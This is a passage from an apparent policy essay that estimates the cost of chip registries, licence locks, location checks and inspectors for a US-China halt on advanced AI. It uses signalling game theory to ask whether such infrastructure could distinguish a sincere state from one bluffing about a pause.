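No credible public estimate exists for the cost of a chip registry that could support a halt. The database would probably be cheap, with most of the money going to finding chips that companies sold years ago and checking that owners report honestly. If BIS ran the registry, it would have to fund it from its own budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close its resource gap.

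There is also no credible cost estimate for licence locks. The closest available hardware price comes from the chipmaker Infineon, which worked out in 2020 what it would take to embed location tracking in a microcontroller, a small and simple chip. The company would have had to do the final programming and testing in secure rooms at a subcontractor's factory. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Infineon's Erik Wood said this would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 chip. The company decided against it.

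It is hard to scale the microcontroller figures up to AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). If a lock added $3 to each chip, it would add $300,000 to the cost of a data centre with 100,000 chips. If it multiplied the price of a $30,000 chip by two and a half, as it did for the microcontroller, it would add $4.5 billion. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to be a useful estimate. It also leaves out the years of research that a tamper-proof lock still needs.

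The Chip Security Act would not pay for locks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes means only that the bill doesn't require them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, wants to go further. He plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

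Avellar and Grunewald say only that on-site visits by inspectors are "labor-intensive and costly". For comparison, the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear safeguards was around €150 million a year in the early 2020s. That budget, funded jointly by its member states, paid for inspections and monitoring in more than 180 countries to check whether they were diverting nuclear material to weapons.

An AI inspectorate could cost less than the IAEA, since it might start with only two countries and a few hundred large sites. But it could also cost more, because a halt would need much closer checks in the United States and China than the IAEA carries out there. The IAEA inspects only a small part of the nuclear industry in those countries, because the non-proliferation treaty does not oblige nuclear-armed states to accept its safeguards. If the two countries had 200 large data centres between them,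 and each site had two permanent inspectors at a full cost of $250,000 a year per inspector, the salaries and expenses would come to $100 million a year. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that the IAEA's budget is a reasonable rough guide.

| Component | Set-up cost | Yearly cost | Who pays | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks, 40 servers | $60,000 to $120,000 | $80,000 to $260,000 | Probably a government agency | Calculated from IAPS, 2024 |
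| Location checks, 100 to 500 servers | No separate figure | $2.5 million to $12.5 million | Undecided | IAPS estimate in Transformer, 2025 |
| Location checks, 39 to 500 servers | No separate figure | About $1 million to $12.5 million, servers only | Undecided; a certified third party would run them | CSET's range, 2026, at IAPS's later price |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Free to customers | Free to customers | Nvidia | Martin, 2026 |
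| Chip registry | No credible estimate | No credible estimate | Government, with reporting costs for owners | None |
| Licence locks | No credible estimate | No credible estimate | Chipmakers, who would probably raise prices | None |
| Inspectors | No credible estimate | Yardstick: about €150 million | Governments | IAEA safeguards budget, early 2020s |

### The bill beside the industry

Even a deliberately high estimate of the cost is small. Suppose the United States doubled the $450 million budget requested for BIS to pay for a registry and its enforcement, funded an inspectorate the size of the IAEA's alone at roughly $170 million a year, and paid for 500 landmark servers. This would add about $630 million a year to its spending, not counting the locks.

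Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors at the start of 2026 to expect about $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, largely on data centres and their equipment. The $630 million is about an eighth of 1 per cent of that. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that one customer in South-East Asia spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, more than seven times the $630 million. The 500 landmark servers would cost about as much each year as 400 AI chips at $30,000 apiece.

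Locks are the exception, because they could plausibly cost billions. But chipmakers and their customers would pay most of that, unless a government subsidised the locks.

### Costs that no budget shows

The customer in Grunewald's example, Megaspeed, rented its chips to Chinese companies, and the US authorities suspect it of smuggling some into China. If location checks had deterred it from buying, Nvidia would have lost far more revenue than the landmark servers would cost in a century. Honest customers might leave too. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer reports that the company fears foreign buyers will stop trusting hardware that the US government can track. Some might turn to Huawei, although its chips are still behind Nvidia's.

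Supporters of tracking expect it to increase sales. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification would let the United States ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. IAPS similarly hopes it would reduce the need for broad export bans. This is plausible for buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia, who may otherwise get no chips. It applies less to customers who can already buy freely, who would get the tracking but no new access.

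The infrastructure also carries security risks. R Street objects that firmware signing would change the part of the chip that protects customers' data from others, including the cloud company that hosts it. It also worries that attackers could disable the landmark servers or use them to reach every chip on the network. Burga disagrees, saying that verification gives attackers no real new opening, although a remote shut-off could. R Street's claim that a network path would defeat the whole purpose of the protected part of the chip seems too strong, because Nvidia's newest chips already identify themselves to remote servers. But every function added to that part means more code that has to be correct.

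A halt would expose more information than export control does. A complete registry, if stolen, would give a saboteur a map of a country's AI industry. Inspectors from a rival state would also see how the best data centres were built, and they could remember what they saw even if governments limited what they recorded.

The chip industry has also fought tracking requirements in Congress. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the "burdensome" requirements in the Chip Security Act, warning that they might cost too much and still fail. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version the committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year, and suspects that industry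 pressure was the reason. That version also lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, so the department could settle for periodic audits that operators can anticipate.

The sponsors have therefore spent a year and a half on a bill that covers only exported chips. They are now trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, with little separate debate, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade—Part 1* (2026). A system for halting AI would apply to American companies' own data centres, so they would presumably fight it harder. Beijing would probably face less open resistance from Chinese companies, so the same system could be much harder politically for Washington to build than for Beijing.

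### "Potentially infeasible"

The SIA also doubts that the technology would work. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, had privately assured him during technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

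Nvidia's behaviour supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence alone because he wants the bill to pass. Two and a half weeks after the account appeared, the company announced that it would require a whole class of customers to use a location tool. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, had told AI Frontiers in 2025 that he did not expect the update to be much work for Nvidia.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that making sense of the data would take "vast infrastructure", though five hundred servers are not vast. It argues more convincingly that location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, since a chip in Singapore might be doing ordinary work for an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. CSET accepts this limit. According to Voltgrid News, it also puts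 the accuracy of timed signals at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

The SIA and Foster may both be right, because "feasible" can mean two things here. Nvidia can clearly make a chip report its approximate location when the owner cooperates. Nobody has shown that the same system would work against a government determined to deceive it. The low cost estimates all assume a cooperative owner, and the cost of a system that could withstand a government's deception is unknown.

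Even so, the parts that governments could start building now would cost them very little. The United States could pay for landmark servers, a registry and several hundred inspectors with what American technology companies spend in about half a day, and it could have Nvidia cover some of that. A great power that meant to cheat could afford this as easily as one that meant to halt, so a rival could learn very little about its intentions from the spending alone.

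## When a sunk cost separates a sincere state from a bluffing one

A bluffing state could afford to build halt infrastructure, but would do so only if it expected to gain more than it spent. So the signal's value depends on how that gain compares with a sincere state's. Political scientists first worked out this comparison for threats of war, where a government that would fight has to distinguish itself from one that would back down.

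### Fearon's model

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tied hands with sunk costs as ways for a leader to make a threat believable. A public promise to fight ties his hands, because voters will punish him if he retreats, while mobilising troops is a sunk cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes Fearon's definition of sunk-cost signals as those that are costly to send but "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". A leader who has mobilised therefore has the same reasons to fight or retreat as before, although mobilising can reveal what he wants.

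Fearon solved a game for each kind of signal and reached two results. First, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. That is, they don't send a signal and then back down when challenged. Second, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a higher risk of war. A leader who ties his hands loses nothing if the threat works, whereas he has to pay for mobilised troops either way. But if the threat fails, he is more likely to fight because he has made it harder to back down. Fearon acknowledged that it is a puzzle why real leaders sometimes bluff, since the logic of the model should stop them.

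Part of the answer may be that few real signals are pure sunk costs, as Fearon remarked. Mobilisation uses up money, but it also makes a war easier to win. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects together and found that bluffing became possible. Fearon's preference for tied hands also assumes that sunk costs are pure. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, finds that a sunk investment can serve a state better than tied hands if it also prepares the state for war, because the preparations remain if the threat fails.

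Halt infrastructure isn't a pure case either. It would make a later halt easier to enforce and some kinds of cheating easier to detect, and it would have uses unrelated to a halt. To see what the spending alone can show, it helps to first ignore these effects and suppose that the money buys the builder only a chance of being believed.

### The condition for a halt signal

Let *S* be what a sincere state gains if its rival believes it, which leads to a pause that both countries honour. Let *B* be what a bluffing state gains if its rival believes it, which leads to a pause that only the rival honours. Let *C* be the cost of the infrastructure, and suppose that a state that doesn't build it is not believed and gains nothing.

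A sincere state will build if *S* − *C* is at least zero. A bluffing state will not build if *B* − *C* is less than zero. The signal separates them only if both are true:

*B* < *C* ≤ *S*

Building the infrastructure separates a sincere state from a bluffing one only if it costs more than the bluffing state would gain from it (*B*), but no more than the sincere state would gain (*S*). If *B* is at least as large as *S*, no cost can separate them.

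The units don't matter, only the comparison. The table shows who would want to build in two cases, assuming that the rival would believe whoever did:

| Cost of the infrastructure | *S* = 50 and *B* = 20 | *S* = 50 and *B* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Both | Both |
| Above 20, up to 50 | Only a sincere state | Both |
| Above 50, up to 80 | Neither | Only a bluffing state |
| Above 80 | Neither | Neither |

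When *B* is 20, a programme that costs 30 separates the two kinds of state. A sincere state would gain 20 overall and a bluffing state would lose 10, so a rival that sees the programme can conclude that the builder is sincere.

When *B* is 80, the same programme is worthless as a signal, because both kinds of state would build it. A rival that thought the chance of sincerity was one in five would still think so afterwards. Making the programme more expensive doesn't help, because the sincere state would give up building at a lower cost than the bluffing one. At a cost of 60, only a bluffing state would have a reason to build. A rival that understood this would treat the programme as evidence of bad faith, and then a bluffing state would not build it either.

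In reality the rival would not know *B*. Suppose that *S* is 50, and that Chinese analysts think *B* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Half of all bluffing states would then pay a cost of 50. If Washington paid it, the analysts should double their odds that it was sincere from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 20 to 33 per cent. A cost of 10 would deter only one bluffing state in ten and raise the probability to about 22 per cent. These figures assume that the higher estimate is enough to make Beijing pause, since no state would pay 50 if Beijing would keep racing anyway.

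A signal can also separate two states that gain equally from being believed, provided it costs one of them more. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes a challenger who may be tough or weak and who gains 10 if the defender gives in. Escalating the crisis costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would lose 1 even if the defender gave in, so he never escalates. The defender therefore knows that any challenger who escalates is tough, and gives in without a war.

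A sunk cost may make a crisis safer even if it fails to separate the types. If the weak challenger's cost is only 7, he sometimes bluffs, exactly as often as he would if escalating cost nothing, so the defender learns nothing extra from seeing a challenger escalate. The risk of war still falls by 70 per cent. A weak challenger now needs a better chance of success to make bluffing worthwhile, so the defender can resist less often without inviting more bluffs.

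A registry could therefore signal readiness to halt even when *B* is as large as *S*, if it did enough extra harm to a bluffing state, for example by exposing chips that the state wanted to hide. Spending money on the registry would not be enough, because landmark servers and inspectors' salaries cost both kinds of state the same.

The programme would also cost too little to separate a sincere state from a bluffing one. If a secret lead in AI were worth $5 billion to a bluffing government, which is only 1 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026, *B* would pay for about eight years of even a generous American programme without licence locks. So even if a sincere state gained much more than a bluffing one, the programme would probably belong in the top row of the table, where both build. A government could fix this by spending several times what the infrastructure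 needed, but it would have trouble explaining the waste to taxpayers.

Political losses count as well. An American administration that forced a domestic registry through Congress over the chip industry's opposition might lose donors and allies, which could hurt it more than the spending. The registry would be a stronger signal from Washington than from Beijing, where companies are less able to resist. But a bluffing administration would also accept the political damage if it expected to gain a large enough lead.

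### The case that a bluffing state gains more

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that sunk costs are poorly suited to reassuring a rival about advanced AI. They consider a future in which the United States is about to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, rather than a pause. Such an advantage would give it enough power to get its way over every other country indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it. They ask how the United States could convince such a rival that it would not use the advantage to destroy other countries' sovereignty.

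Their appendices model this as a game in three steps. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first chooses how much to spend on a signal. The rival sees the spending and decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Let *W* be what a war would cost each side, and *V* what an aggressive United States would gain by exploiting its advantage. A restrained United States would gain nothing from exploiting it. If the rival believes the signal, a restrained United States avoids the war, so its gain is *W*. An aggressive one avoids the same war and also gets to exploit its advantage:

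*S* = *W*

*B* = *W* + *V*

Since *V* is greater than zero, *B* is always larger than *S*. If a war means a loss of 50 and exploitation is worth 30, *S* is 50 and *B* is 80. A restrained state would rather face the war than accept a sunk cost above 50, but an aggressive state would accept up to 80 to look restrained, so no sunk cost can separate the types.

Patell and Guest find that the signal still fails if they assume an aggressive state would hate to leave its advantage unused because its rival might then catch up. An aggressive state that has avoided the war will use the advantage anyway. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state has to pay them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

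Tied hands can work where sunk costs can't. If exploiting the advantage carries a penalty larger than *V*, even an aggressive state prefers to hold back, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. Reducible costs can work in a similar way. But it is difficult to make the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and a dominant United States might not care what other governments thought of it. Patell and Guest see one indirect use for sunk costs, since voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government also wasted money on it.

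They identify two further problems that affect every kind of costly signal. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a signal sent today shows how a country behaves while others can still constrain it, which may reveal little about how it would behave with overwhelming power. The second is that if AI makes the economy grow enormously, a sum that seems large now could seem trivial later.

The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change after it has sent the signal. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose a signal has proved that the United States is restrained today, but there is a probability *p* that it will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. A rival that doesn't attack expects to lose *p* × *L*, where *L* is its loss if the United States exploits the advantage. Attacking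 costs *W*, so the rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *W* / *L*

If the rival would lose 50 from a war and 500 from being exploited, it will attack once *p* exceeds 10 per cent, however convincing the original signal was.

The argument is strongest when everyone knows that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less certain. These rivals might doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was close to gaining it, or that Americans wanted to use it against them. A rival with these doubts might need only a little more reassurance to decide against war, and several weak signals together might provide it. Patell and Guest leave open how restraint would work as a strategy for two countries at once.

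### Applying the argument to a mutual pause

A bluffing state in a mutual pause would still have to gain a lead in secret, using only the computing power it could hide, while its rival was free to restart at any time. Its expected gain from cheating would therefore be much smaller than the value of a decisive advantage. The penalty for failing to convince the rival would be a continuation of the race both countries are already in, not an immediate war.

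The central step of the argument does carry over. In Patell and Guest's game, both types gain the same amount from avoiding war, and the aggressive type expects an additional gain. If a sincere and a bluffing state both valued an honest pause at 50, and the bluffing state expected to gain another 30 by cheating, *B* would again be 80.

This is true however small the extra gain is. A bluffing state values cheating more than an honest pause, since otherwise it would not cheat. So *B* can be smaller than *S* only if a sincere state values the pause itself more than a bluffing state does, by a margin larger than what the bluffing state expects to gain from cheating.

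Fear of losing control of AI could bring *B* below *S*. Suppose a lead would be worth 80 to a bluffing state that kept control of its AI, but the state thinks it has an even chance of losing control. If racing openly would have carried the same risk of disaster, the lead is worth about 40 to that state. If *S* is 50, a signal that costs between 40 and 50 would separate the types.

However, a state this frightened might prefer to stop, and it would still be a bluffing state only if it valued an honest pause at less than 40. The signal therefore screens out a bluffing state that is worried enough to discount the prize but not enough to give it up. Some governments may fall within that range, but it is narrow. If officials in both capitals came to share MIRI's view that nobody knows how to control such systems, more governments would be sincere to begin with, and each could trust the other more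 before either had built anything.

The public record suggests that this fear is not yet strong enough. A Chinese analyst who read what Trump and Bessent have said about keeping ahead of China would probably conclude that Washington values a lead highly and that *B* is large.

The power shift problem is weaker in a mutual pause, because the pause is meant to stop either country from gaining overwhelming power. The problem returns if a secret project succeeds, or if the pause ends with one country well ahead.

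The type shift problem could be worse, because the halt that MIRI proposes might last for decades. Let *G* be what a rival gains from a pause that both countries honour, and let *L* now be what it loses if it pauses while the other cheats. If a sincere partner turns to cheating with probability *p*, the rival should pause only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is at least *p* × *L*, or

*p* ≤ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

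With *G* at 100 and *L* at 300, the limit is 25 per cent. The chance of cheating could easily exceed that over a long halt. If each new American administration had a 10 per cent chance of deciding to cheat, the chance that at least one of the next five would do so would be 41 per cent.

But a rival can keep checking and resume its own work if it finds evidence of cheating, so it doesn't have to commit for five administrations. This makes *L* smaller than it would be if exploitation were final. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help because it keeps providing new evidence about a government's aims. Yearly funding could do the same. If Congress renewed the inspectors' budget under a new president, Beijing would learn something about that president's government that it could not learn from his predecessor's spending. Funding that Congress can cancel gives Beijing less assurance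 about the future, but Beijing learns more from each renewal than from an automatic payment. A renewal is informative only if a bluffing government would be less likely to approve it than a sincere one.

### Reassurance that gives something up

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. In his theory, a state signals that it is trustworthy by cooperating first in a way the other side could exploit.

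Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with numbers. Two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what happened, and then choose once more. Each state may be benign or hostile:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
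| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Hostile and benign states lose the same amount if the other side exploits their cooperation. But a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, which a benign state would not want to do. A hostile state therefore loses more by cooperating, much as Slantchev's weak challenger lost more by escalating.

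If the stakes in the first round are too low, a hostile state will cooperate at first and exploit its rival later, when there is more to gain, but if they are too high, a benign state will be afraid to cooperate. Let *a* be the importance of the first round relative to the second, and *t* the probability each state assigns to the other being benign. Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't, and that a benign state cooperates in the second round only if the other state cooperated in the first.

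A hostile state that refuses at once gets 2*at* on average. If it pretends to be benign, it gets *a*(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second. It has no reason to pretend if *a* is at least 2*t*. A similar comparison for a benign state shows that it will take the risk if *a* is no more than 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*). When *t* is below one half, the first step separates the types if

2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

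If each state puts the chance that the other is benign at one in five, the first round has to be between 40 and 67 per cent as important as the second. At one in ten, the range is 20 to 25 per cent. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, so two benign states in Kydd's model can always find a gesture of the right size. This is Kydd's reply to the offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other. They argue that any gesture safe enough for a benign state to make is also safe enough for a hostile one.

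Kydd and the offensive realists both describe rational states, but real officials may not respond as either expects. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, people cooperated less often than it predicted.

Kydd's result is compatible with Patell and Guest's, though the two seem to conflict. In Patell and Guest's game, a hostile state waits because it can gain much more later than it has to give up now. The same thing happens in Kydd's model when *a* is too small. His range exists only because the first step can be large compared with what comes later. If the later prize is world dominance, few governments could offer a large enough first step. However, Yoder and Haynes note that later work has extended Kydd's theory to rivals whose relative power is shifting and still found reassurance possible.

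A state that builds a registry gives up no chips, stops no training runs, and risks very little if its rival fails to respond. This makes the registry an easy first step for a sincere state that doesn't yet trust anyone, but it is just as easy for a bluffing state. By Kydd's reasoning, the step is therefore too small to distinguish the two.

To distinguish itself more clearly from a bluffing state, the builder would have to give up something that a bluffing state wants to keep. It could let the rival's inspectors into its biggest data centres or suspend its largest training runs for three months. A bluffing state might refuse inspections that threatened its secret project, or lose valuable time by suspending its work. A sincere state would also take a risk, because the rival might learn from the inspections or use the three months to catch up. Halt infrastructure would help make these steps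 possible, since inspectors can't check a suspension without knowing where the chips are. It may therefore reassure the rival much more through what the government lets the rival do with it than through what the government spent on it.

### Sunk costs in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. It classes licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms and large investments in AI testing facilities as sunk costs. It classes long-term verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centres as installment costs. Halt infrastructure would involve both sunk and installment costs.

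The classification partly supports the idea that building can be a signal, but it doesn't establish that any of these measures would separate a sincere state from a bluffing one. To show that, CSET would need to compare the cost of each measure with what a bluffing state stood to gain. A country racing to build advanced AI would also want test facilities, if only to find out whether its models worked. Companies would bear much of the cost of licensing, so it would reveal a government's intentions only to the extent that the government suffered for imposing it.

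CSET's general definition of a costly signal also fits some of its examples poorly. It describes costly signals as those for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. This is true of tied hands but not of sunk costs. A government that builds a test facility and later refuses to halt has already paid for the facility, and pays nothing more for refusing. If it had also promised to halt if tests gave certain results, breaking that promise might cost it something, but the cost would come from the promise rather than the facility.

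CSET warns that governments can misread such signals, and that private companies may have different interests from the states where they are based. It recommends discussing costly signals with rivals in focused dialogues, to learn what each side assumes. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could do this. American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts whether a domestic chip registry would change their view of American intentions, or whether only access to data centres would. The Chinese officials would have a reason to ask for more than they needed. But if they said a registry would make no difference, Washington would at least know not to count on it as a signal.

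## How standing capacity changes the price of halting and of cheating

A state that built halt infrastructure would have a standing capacity to halt, as well as proof that it had spent the money. The registry, locks and inspectors would still be in place when the government had to choose between halting and carrying on, and they would change the drawbacks of each choice.

### Paying for part of a halt in advance

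A state that halted would recover some of its early spending, which makes that part a reducible cost. Quek developed the theory for threats of war and describes three ways a state can recover such a cost.

The simplest way for a state to make a later war cost it less is to pay part of the cost in advance, by buying weapons. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. A state can also spend on making war less painful, for example by building bomb shelters. These save civilians, even though they don't help win battles, so the government has less to fear from carrying out its threat. Finally, a government that raises taxes for defence loses political support at once, but may win it back if war comes and voters decide it was right.

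Quek's main example is civil defence. The economist Thomas Schelling thought it an underrated signal, and Carl Spaatz, who had led the US Air Force, argued that shelter-building could be one of the best indicators of Soviet intentions. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme that could not have helped the troops in Berlin. During the Cuban crisis a year later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received this report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. But he also learned that US forces had gone on higher alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

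Each part of a halt programme could lower the price of halting in all three ways:

| | Chip registry | Licence locks | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid in advance** | Officials have already searched old sales records | Engineers have already developed and fitted the hardware | The state has already recruited and trained them |
| **Cheaper in substance** | Officials know which sites to close and can leave the rest alone | Hospital software keeps running while training stops | The state confirms sooner that its rival has halted |
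| **Offset by gains at home** | A government that fought the chip industry over the registry looks far-sighted | Companies that paid for locks can keep serving permitted customers | An agency that critics called wasteful proves its use |

Paying for the programme in advance would hardly reduce the cost of a halt, because the programme would cost so little compared with the data centres left idle. Selective locks could save much more, because they would let the economy keep the AI it already uses.

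However, preparation is a weaker signal for a halt than for a war. A state that bluffs about fighting has to back down in public, and then its shelters are wasted. A state that secretly cheats on a halt doesn't have to back down, and its preparations remain useful. It closes its known data centres, shows them to its own inspectors, keeps its hospital software running, and saves as much as a sincere state would. If preparation cut the cost of a halt by 10, *S* would rise from 50 to 60 and *B* from 80 to 90, and still no sunk cost would separate the two. Preparation can show that a government would close its data centres at all when the time came, which helps a rival who doubts that but not one who is worried about a secret project.

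Scholars disagree about whether prepayment signals anything, even in war. Slantchev reports that an earlier study by Rector treated mobilisation only as prepayment and found that it signalled nothing. Quek thinks prepayment makes a threat more believable, and the people he surveyed agreed, even when the cost was low.

Slantchev argues that Rector missed that mobilisation also ties a state's hands by improving its chance of winning. A government that would have backed down without the troops may prefer to fight once it has them. Two states may each mobilise enough to make war worthwhile but too little to make the other give in, and then fight even though neither is still uncertain about the other.

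Halt infrastructure would similarly make halting more attractive, but it would not make racing less attractive, so it would only weakly commit the builder to halting. To commit itself firmly, the builder would have to stand to lose something if it kept racing.

### A deposit that a cheat would forfeit

Patell and Guest reverse Quek's idea that a state recovers its costs by fighting. Their state recovers its costs by leaving a decisive advantage unused, and forfeits the money, like a deposit, if it exploits the advantage. If the deposit is large enough, the prospect of losing it restrains even an aggressive state.

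The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose a bluffing state values an honest pause at 50 and successful cheating at 80. A deposit above 30 would keep it honest if it was sure to lose the deposit by cheating.

A neutral third party could hold the deposit in escrow, but Patell and Guest see problems with this. If the holder returns the deposit on a fixed date, the state can wait until then, collect it and break its word. To avoid this, Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit and placing them in a country the state doesn't control. The state could operate the chips remotely, so the holder would never need to return them. The state might also take the deposit by force, though that would be harder if the holder were ready to destroy it.

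The remaining difficulty is the size of the deposit. Patell and Guest doubt that any politically acceptable sum would outweigh the gain from a decisive advantage, especially once AI had made the economy much larger. They suggest a deposit that grows with the economy or, more speculatively, one made up of things AI can't make plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

Chips would be an unusually suitable deposit for a halt, because sending them abroad would also remove some of the means of cheating. But at $30,000 a chip, a $100 billion deposit would take about 3.3 million chips, roughly a sixth of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today.

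A penalty could also be automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any participant report a serious breach, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Patell and Guest imagine a similar trigger that would lock a state's AI systems or cut the power to its military data centres. The heavier the penalty, the more a state would want to be sure that its rival couldn't set off the trigger with false evidence.

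### Catching a secret project

Deposits and automatic penalties deter cheating only if someone detects it. Detection can also help on its own, by making a secret project less likely to benefit the cheater.

Take the case where *S* is 50 and *B* is 80, so that no sunk cost separates the types. Now suppose that the builder opens its system to the rival, who can check the registry against factory records and send inspectors to any site. The rival would catch a secret project with probability 0.7, and a project that it caught would gain nothing. A bluffing state's expected gain falls to

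*B* = (1 − 0.7) × 80 = 24

Any programme cost above 24 and up to 50 now separates sincere states from bluffing ones. If the programme costs 30, a sincere state still comes out 20 ahead, while a bluffing one expects to lose 6.

| Chance of catching a secret project | What a bluffing state expects to gain | Costs that separate the types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | None |
| 0.3 | 56 | None |
| 0.5 | 40 | Above 40, up to 50 |
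| 0.7 | 24 | Above 24, up to 50 |
| 0.9 | 8 | Above 8, up to 50 |

Detection starts to help once its probability exceeds 37.5 per cent, where *B* drops below *S*. Detection also lets a cheaper programme work as a signal. If a secret lead were worth $5 billion, a 70 per cent chance of detection would cut its expected value to $1.5 billion. Spending on a programme of $630 million a year would exceed that in under two and a half years, compared with eight years without detection. But if the lead were worth $500 billion, the bluffing state would still expect to gain $150 billion and would pay for any programme on offer.

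The shakiest of the assumptions behind this result is that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who discovers a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model knows about the run but had no warning of it. If the cheat kept half its gain when caught, *B* would be 24 + 0.7 × 40 = 52, and the signal would fail again. If a cheat who was caught instead gained nothing and paid a fine of 20, *B* would be only 10.

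The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accused a sincere state one time in five, and each false accusation ended the pause, *S* would drop from 50 to 40 and the range of useful costs would shrink.

Finally, the bluffing state will cheat for an expected 24 only if it values an honest pause at less than that. If it valued one at 50, it would build the infrastructure, abandon its secret project and keep its word. The rival would learn nothing about its type, but would get the pause it wanted. Good detection would deter such a state from cheating rather than expose it.

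Whether 0.7 is realistic depends mostly on the size of the project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

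That applies to sites nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They estimate that around a million chips may have no traceable owner. They stress that the evidence on concealment is thin, so 0.7 could be too high or too low for a hidden cluster of a given size.

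A bluffing state would leave its secret chips off its own registry, so the rival would have to rely on factory records to notice that they were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went straight into monitored sites, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, among those already sold. That favours starting to track chips early, because each year of tracking leaves fewer to find.

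But progress in AI research would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a secret project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites to spot. This is one reason their draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

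### The price of being seen

A rival can't catch more cheating without seeing more, and what it sees may be useful to it in other ways. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. In their view, this is why states often refuse inspections, even though inspections could calm the fear of secret cheating that is usually given as the reason arms control is rare.

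In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring sometimes misses a weapons programme but never reports one that doesn't exist. The more open the first state is, the more likely the other is to catch it arming, and the better the other may do in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

- The monitoring state must see enough to make cheating a bad bet. This sets a minimum level of openness.
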